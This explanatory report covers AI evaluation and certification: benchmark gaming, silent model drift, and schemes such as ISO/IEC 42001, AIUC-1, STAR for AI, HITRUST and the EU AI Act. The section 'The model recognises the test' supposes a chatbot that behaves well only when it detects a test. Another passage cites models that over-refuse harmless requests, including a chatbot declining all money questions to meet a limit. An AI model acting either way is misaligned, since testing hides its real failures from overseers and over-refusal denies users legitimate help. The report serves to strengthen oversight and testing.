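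Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and limit how many variants a company can test at once. Inside a company, a log of every run serves the same purpose. Even when developers report honestly, they may leave out details a reader needs. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers' reports on chemical and biological tests varied considerably, and that developers could easily add basic facts such as the number of questions.

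### The system has changed since the test

A company that builds on another firm's model may not know when that model changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift from product drift. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but delivers it differently, for example with new safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. Providers make both kinds of change unilaterally and may announce them only in documentation they can edit at any time.

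Silent changes to a model can have large effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a smaller example, in which database code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. A silent change could explain this, but so could the randomness of a model's answers.

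*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of how much an update changes a system's behaviour:

drift = share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

For the savings chatbot, the outcomes might be to answer, decline, or refer the customer to an adviser. If the new version's outcome differs from the old version's for 40 of 1,000 fixed requests, drift is 4%. Some or all of that drift may be normal variation between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version's answers differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when researchers repeated a question. The savings company should therefore run the old version twice first to measure how much its outcomes normally vary.

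The measure also doesn't detect changes within an outcome, such as when both versions answer a question but only the new one recommends a particular fund. *RADE* therefore pairs the measure with a check of whether the answers are correct.

The company's own changes matter just as much. According to Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, the rules of the AILuminate safety benchmark treat a system as untested if it gets new standing instructions after its test. By that standard, the savings company cannot rely on its supplier's grade, because its chatbot has different instructions and its own document collection. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that such changes in regulated software may require a new assessment even when the product's visible code is unchanged.

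The way people work with a system can also change after it is tested. ISO/IEC give the example of pilots whose flying skills declined as cockpits became more automated. Recruiters who check the ranking software carefully in its first month may trust it more and check it less a year later, so an early trial could overstate how many errors they would catch.

### The model recognises the test

Some recent models output text during a test saying that they are being tested. If a model also behaves differently when it detects a test, the result does not show how it will behave with customers.

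Suppose the savings chatbot recognises 80% of test conversations as tests and never gives prohibited advice in them, but gives it in 2% of all other conversations. Its failure rate in the test is 0.2 × 2% = 0.4%, well below the company's limit of 1%. If it mistakes no real conversation for a test, its failure rate with customers is 2%, twice the limit. It has about a 30% chance of completing 299 test conversations without giving prohibited advice, compared with 0.2% if it behaved in the test as it does with customers. A larger test would estimate the 0.4% rate more precisely, but would not correct for the difference between that rate and the rate with customers.

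A model may mention that it is being tested and still behave as usual, so such a statement is a reason to investigate the result rather than discard it. Testers can compare failure rates in conversations with and without such statements, though the model may recognise some tests without mentioning them. They can also make the test harder to recognise by using real customers' questions with the fragments and spelling mistakes left in.

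### The score becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum score, but a customer, a certification scheme or a company's own objective under clause 6.2 might. Staff can then meet the target by raising the score without improving the system.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated the second possibility by training versions of a model on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. When they raised the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a benchmark of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

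A safety score can have the same problem. Desai and colleagues found that models with better scores for refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on benchmarks of over-refusal, which check whether a model also refuses harmless ones. The savings chatbot could meet its 1% limit by declining every question about money. To guard against this, the company can also set a minimum share of legitimate questions that the chatbot must answer. MLCommons, which runs AILuminate, tries to prevent something similar by forbidding developers to tune a system to refuse the particular topics in its test. It may ban systems that break its rules, but it relies partly on developers' own declarations to detect violations.

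### What the remedies cost

None of the usual remedies deals with every problem.

| Remedy | Main cost | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test items | Experts must keep writing new ones | Outsiders cannot judge whether the items suit the use |
| Tests on the organisation's own use | Staff must collect and label realistic cases | The company marks its own work, and customers cannot compare suppliers |
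| Thresholds fixed beforehand | A narrow miss can delay a release | The threshold may be too lenient |
| Reported uncertainty | Larger samples and some statistical skill | A precise figure may measure the wrong thing |
| Repeated testing after changes | Computing and reviewers' time for every change | The supplier may not announce a change |
| Monitoring in use | People must assess real conversations and protect customers' privacy | Customers meet the failure first |
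| Accredited laboratories | Fees, delay and access to the system | A competent laboratory can run an unsuitable test |

Hidden test items become less useful over time because they can leak. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that even benchmarks with restricted access can leak into training data, for example when developers train one model on another's output. Ghosh and colleagues identify a more basic problem, which is that testers have to send the hidden prompts to the developer's servers when the system runs there. MLCommons therefore plans to refresh its prompts periodically and requires developers to label results from retired versions as obsolete.

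Reporting uncertainty would make many scores look less impressive. Ghosh and colleagues say that AILuminate's margin of error can span more than one grade, mostly because the AI models that judge the answers make mistakes. A customer who prefers a chatbot graded "very good" to one graded "good" may therefore be relying on measurement error. A margin of error that covers only the choice of test questions would leave out the judging mistakes.

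Repeated testing can be expensive for companies that use large public benchmarks. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a cost of $40,000 to run nine benchmarks once on nine models, and an estimate that the cost of benchmarking the most advanced models is rising three- to eighteenfold each year. A company can run a few hundred test conversations of its own for far less, though people still have to check the answers. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of cases, which shows what has changed, and a fresh set.

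Monitoring is the most direct check on changes after release and on models that recognise when they are being tested, because it examines real use. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 300 works on AI governance and identified three systemic problems, one of which is that tests poorly reflect the risks of real use. But ordinary software monitoring is not enough. In an example from *AI Assurance* (2026), a travel assistant is told to recommend non-stop flights first, but sometimes stops doing so after an unannounced update to the underlying model. This produces no error message, so a tool that tracks only errors and response times will miss it. Catching it requires someone to score a sample of the answers regularly.

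Another weakness is that the company usually runs its own tests. Using an independent laboratory addresses this. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires them to be competent and impartial, to show that their methods suit the intended use, and to evaluate measurement uncertainty. They must also compare their results with those of other laboratories where possible. An accreditation body checks all this for a stated list of tests, so customers should confirm that the list includes the test they need.

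For AI, the comparison between laboratories may be the most valuable part. If three laboratories test the same version of the savings chatbot and report failure rates of 0.5%, 0.6% and 4%, at least one probably defines prohibited advice differently. But agreement would not show that they had chosen the right test. Three laboratories could report the same BBQ score to two decimal places, and that score might still reflect reasoning more than bias.

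The client can also weaken the evidence without any misconduct by the laboratory. It usually pays the laboratory's fees, and it may commission several reports and show customers only the best one. An auditor should therefore ask for every report the client commissioned.

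## How do certification schemes and laws combine management audits with technical tests?

A laboratory tests an AI system, and a certification body audits the organisation behind it. A customer who wants both kinds of evidence can collect them separately or look for a scheme that requires both.

### A management certificate inside product certification

ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certification bodies, provides the formal route for combining management audits with technical tests. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product certification scheme to include certification under ISO/IEC 42001 and to use an existing certificate "to avoid double tests".

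A certification scheme for recruitment software might have two rules. The first is that recall for applicants with and without a career break may differ by at most 5 percentage points. The second is that the supplier must control changes to the software and handle complaints. If the supplier already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the product certifier can use it as evidence for the second rule instead of auditing the same processes again. The certifier still needs a test result for the recall rule, because the certificate doesn't include one.

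Under ISO/IEC 17065, a product certifier may rely on work completed before the application only if it takes responsibility for the results and satisfies itself that whoever did the work was competent. The certifier should also read the scope and the statement of applicability, since the company might have excluded the control on verification and validation.

A company cannot put a label on its software based on its management certificate, and the certificate must state this. If a scheme owner wants to offer a mark for AI products, another standard, ISO/IEC 17030 on marks of conformity, applies. ISO/IEC 42006 also separates management systems from products in its insurance requirements. Certification bodies must have cover for damage that arises when a client breaches its organisational obligations, with a note that this "is not product liability".

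### ISO/IEC 42007: guidance for people who design schemes

ISO/IEC 42007 will offer guidance on deciding which systems a scheme covers, which properties it assesses and who may assess them. ISO describes it as a high-level framework for developing and operating conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, including certification schemes. The committee on AI is writing it jointly with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. DIN, the German standards body, lists a draft dated August 2026 in its catalogue (*ISO/IEC DIS 42007*, 2026), with public comments open until 3 November 2026.

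ISO's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early proposal, used the term "joint certification" for a scheme that certifies both an AI system and its organisation's management system under ISO/IEC 42001. It records that supporters considered joint certification the strongest basis for trust, while some critics found the label confusing because many product schemes already assess the manufacturer's management. Others thought the text gave ISO/IEC 42001 too much prominence, given the EU AI Act. The most serious objection was that an organisation sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, so its management system may fall short of what other people would accept.

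Joint certification can answer that objection only if the scheme sets the pass mark for the product. If the ranking company could use its own F1 threshold of 0.65 in the product test, the second certificate would have the same weakness as the first.

The proposal lists 25 properties that a scheme might assess, from accuracy to truthfulness. The drafters expected each scheme to choose only a few, and planned to drop any property that nobody could describe in a way that could be assessed. They also suggested that a scheme owner could consider an applicant's management system when deciding how thoroughly to examine its product. Testing a certified company's software less thoroughly could save effort, but it would be risky, because Aravind and Christmann's study of ISO 14001 found that certification did not distinguish companies that implemented the standard well from those that implemented it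 poorly. The proposal is two years older than the current draft, so the committee may have changed these passages.

### AIUC-1: audits and tests of AI agents

Some private schemes already combine management audits with technical tests. One is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up that also sells insurance for them. In July 2026, AIUC sent the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, a description of the scheme together with its full requirements. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* says that outside auditors it accredits assess a company's controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate.

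AIUC illustrates the method with an agent that might pay a refund without permission. Evidence about controls includes the settings that restrict which tools the agent can use, its transaction limits and the log of its tool calls. Testers then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions or reach restricted data. The report records the acceptance criteria, findings, any repairs and retests, and remaining risk. An auditor can therefore compare what the settings should prevent with what the agent does in the tests.

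The July 2026 release has 51 active requirements. Six of them call for third-party tests at least every three months:

- resistance to adversarial attacks;
- harmful outputs;
- outputs outside the agent's intended scope;
- other high-risk outputs that the company has identified;
- invented facts;
- unsafe use of tools.

Frequent testing limits how long a fault can last. If a fault appears at a random time and the next test catches it, it will last about six weeks on average with quarterly tests and six months with annual tests. But the requirements do not set a maximum failure rate, so a buyer needs to read the test report as well as the certificate. For two of the most serious risks, help with cyberattacks and with weapons of mass destruction, the main evidence is test results from the underlying model's own developer.

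Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1*, says AIUC-1 complements ISO/IEC 42001, which covers governance across an organisation, whereas AIUC-1 examines a particular deployment. Companies can start with either. Sigman works for Schellman, the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor, which also certifies organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. BSI does both kinds of work too. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, its role in AIUC-1 is to audit governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

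An AIUC-1 certificate does not show that a company has a full management system, because AIUC classes its requirement for a quality management system as optional. AIUC also warns banks that a provider's certificates do not show whether a bank has configured and controlled its own deployment properly.

The main criticism concerns AIUC's many roles. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. This gives AIUC an incentive to test carefully,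 but a weaker one for certified agents it does not insure.

According to Sigman, AIUC's own team looks for gaps in the client's controls before the tests and helps the client close them. ISO/IEC 42006 would prohibit a certification body from giving this kind of help to an ISO/IEC 42001 client. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence".

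The scope of AIUC-1 certification is another weakness. Zeltser notes that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. A buyer should check that the report covers the configuration it will use. The buyer should also ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### STAR for AI: controls and questionnaires

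By contrast, STAR for AI, a scheme from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, relies mainly on documents and audits. It uses a common list of controls, called the AI Controls Matrix, and a public registry, according to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*.

At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about how its AI service implements the controls. For a score and a badge, it can also submit the answers to Valid-AI-ted, an automated quality check from the Cloud Security Alliance that uses a large language model. Such a check can find vague or missing answers, but it cannot show that a control works.

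Level 2 adds third-party assurance. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched it in November 2025 and based it on ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first companies to reach it. The Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* now lists four routes: ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001, both together, or SOC 2, a type of auditor's report on a service company's controls. Each route also requires the questionnaire and its automated score. All four lead to a Level 2 badge, so a buyer cannot tell from the badge alone whether a company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

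None of these components is a technical test of the AI system, although auditors may examine tests that the company has commissioned. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tell auditors to check whether technical audits such as red teaming follow a formal process. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, for companies that build applications on a model, recommend looking for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists. The AP guidelines also call for independent audits of the controls at least every 12 months.

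Test records are useful evidence about the process, but the auditor must still judge how thorough the tests were. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* presents the scheme's first version as meeting an immediate need while new assessment technologies develop, so direct tests could be added later.

### HITRUST: the security of one deployed system

HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, offers a narrower certificate. To get it, a company adds an AI security assessment to one of HITRUST's existing security assessments. According to HITRUST's press release in CIO Influence, an external assessor examines the controls, then HITRUST reviews and scores the work and decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on the assessment.

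Only systems already in operation qualify. According to HITRUST (2024), the company that deploys an AI application can obtain the certificate, but a software development team cannot. A customer that uses someone else's online service cannot certify that service either. The ranking company could therefore seek a certificate for the service it runs, but the employers who subscribe to it could not.

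The HITRUST specification requires security evaluations such as AI red teaming, so assessors look for technical tests alongside access controls, training and logs. The certificate concerns security, so even a thorough assessment would not reveal that the ranking software overlooks applicants with career breaks.

HITRUST presents its requirements as a companion to ISO/IEC 42001, which covers many kinds of AI risk but, by design, does not cover cybersecurity in depth. A draft of its crosswalk pairs red teaming with operational planning under clause 8. It pairs the control on verification and validation with change control, although a red-team test would seem to fit there too. HITRUST cautions that its requirements may not fully cover the matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001. Two governance rows in the draft also need correcting because they cite headings that do not exist in that standard, such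 as "Governance oversight of AI". These headings appear to come from ISO/IEC 38507, a separate standard on the governance of AI.

| | AIUC-1 | STAR for AI Level 2 | HITRUST AI security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An AI agent as deployed, and the controls around it | An AI service's controls, with a management system or SOC 2 audit | Security controls of a deployed AI system |
| Technical tests | AIUC tests the agent | No test by the scheme; auditors may check the company's tests | Requirements include evaluations such as red teaming |
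| Assessor | Auditors accredited by AIUC | Independent auditors, plus automated scoring of answers | External assessor, then HITRUST |
| Frequency | Tests every three months; audit every year | Guidelines call for independent audits at least yearly | Certificate lasts one or two years |
| Relation to ISO/IEC 42001 | Complementary | One of several routes | Partly mapped |

For a bank choosing an AI customer service agent, AIUC-1 provides the most direct evidence of how the agent behaves, but it also gives one company the most control over the result. An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has stronger independence rules but provides much less information about the agent. The bank could reasonably ask for both, then run a small test with its own customers' questions.

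### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to have a quality management system that covers testing. The article lists 13 elements of the management system, several of which correspond to parts of ISO/IEC 42001, such as risk management, data management and a framework of responsibilities. One element covers the procedures for examining, testing and validating the AI system before, during and after development, including how often to do so.

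ISO/IEC 42001 certification can help a company prepare for Article 17 of the EU AI Act, but does not by itself establish compliance. Under Article 40, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, but only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. European standards bodies have drafted a separate standard for this purpose, prEN 18286, on quality management systems. It went out for public comment in October 2025.

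The two standards also have different aims. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose the scope of its management system and its criteria for acceptable risk. The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, so the ranking company cannot justify unlawful discrimination by saying the risk is within its own limits. Article 17 also requires procedures for reporting serious incidents under the Act and for monitoring systems after they go on sale. A general management system might include these procedures, but a certificate does not show that they meet the Act's rules.

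Complying fully with Article 17 would fulfil only one of the provider's duties. The Act separately requires each high-risk system to meet requirements for data, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight. The ranking company would need evidence about both its software and its management.

Catalogue pages give different statuses for the European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001. The entry for the draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, still shows the enquiry that began in November 2025 and a publication date in January 2028. The entry for the adopted text of ISO (2023) shows that CEN approved it on 13 March 2026 and that Slovenia published its national edition in May. The adoption is therefore complete at the European level, and the draft's entry is out of date.

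Adopting a standard as a European standard does not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act. The European foreword does not mention the Act, and the table of contents does not list the annex that harmonised standards normally include to link their clauses to the law's articles. A company that buys the European edition gets the same requirements as before, with no added legal presumption that it conforms with the Act.

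### When EU assessors must test

The Act provides two main procedures for checking a high-risk system before it goes on the market. Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system and examines its technical documentation against the requirements. Recruitment software follows this procedure, so the ranking company would not need an outside auditor.

The Annex VII procedure involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess conformity. The procedure applies to some biometric systems, for example when the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. The notified body assesses both the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can require more evidence or further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests.

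This rule goes further than ISO/IEC 17021-1, which allows certification auditors to rely on the client's tests. It also gives the provider a reason to test properly. But its reach is limited because most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act follow the self-assessment procedure. A European technical report listed under iTeh's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* covers how third-party certification under ISO/IEC 17065 could apply to high-risk systems.

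General-purpose models come under different rules. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, whatever management standard the providers follow. The code of practice that Prandi and colleagues compared with public benchmarks helps providers meet such duties.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems, including those in Article 17. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Compliance guides therefore give different dates depending on when they were written, and a provider should check the consolidated text of the Act.

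### Outside auditors in the United States

The US federal approach relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Reuters also reports a 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls.

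These deadlines concern people and controls, and none of them specifies a technical test, a benchmark or a maximum failure rate. An auditor checking a company's controls could ask to see its test results, as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can, but whether the auditor must do so will depend on the standards and the auditor's contract.

The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could use that time to learn how a company works, but could hardly judge conformity without agreed criteria. The companies also choose their own auditors, which produced badly misleading reports in Gujarat. Random repeat tests by someone else would be a safeguard here too.

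### Graded audits of frontier AI companies

In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit, proposed four AI Assurance Levels for how deeply to audit the companies that build the most capable AI. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would have secure access to the company's unpublished information.

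The levels run from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. AVERI recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At higher levels, outsiders have more reason to trust the auditor's conclusions, but the company's AI is not necessarily safer, since a very thorough audit might find serious faults.

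ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have no comparable scale. A client can receive the same certificate whether it withheld its source code or let auditors watch engineers repeat a test. A stated level would show readers how much the auditors could see, which matters most when the auditors report no problems.

Protecting against deception is the hardest part. A company could give auditors a different model from the one its customers use, or leave unfavourable results out of the file. To detect this, auditors would need ways to confirm which model is running and to compare test records with independent logs. Such access could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses, so companies have legitimate reasons to resist it. The checks would also take far longer than the few days an ordinary certification audit allows.

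Alongside the grade, a reader would still need to know which claims the auditors examined and which systems they tested. An AAL-2 audit of a company's protection against model theft, for example, would not show how well the company tests its models for harmful advice.
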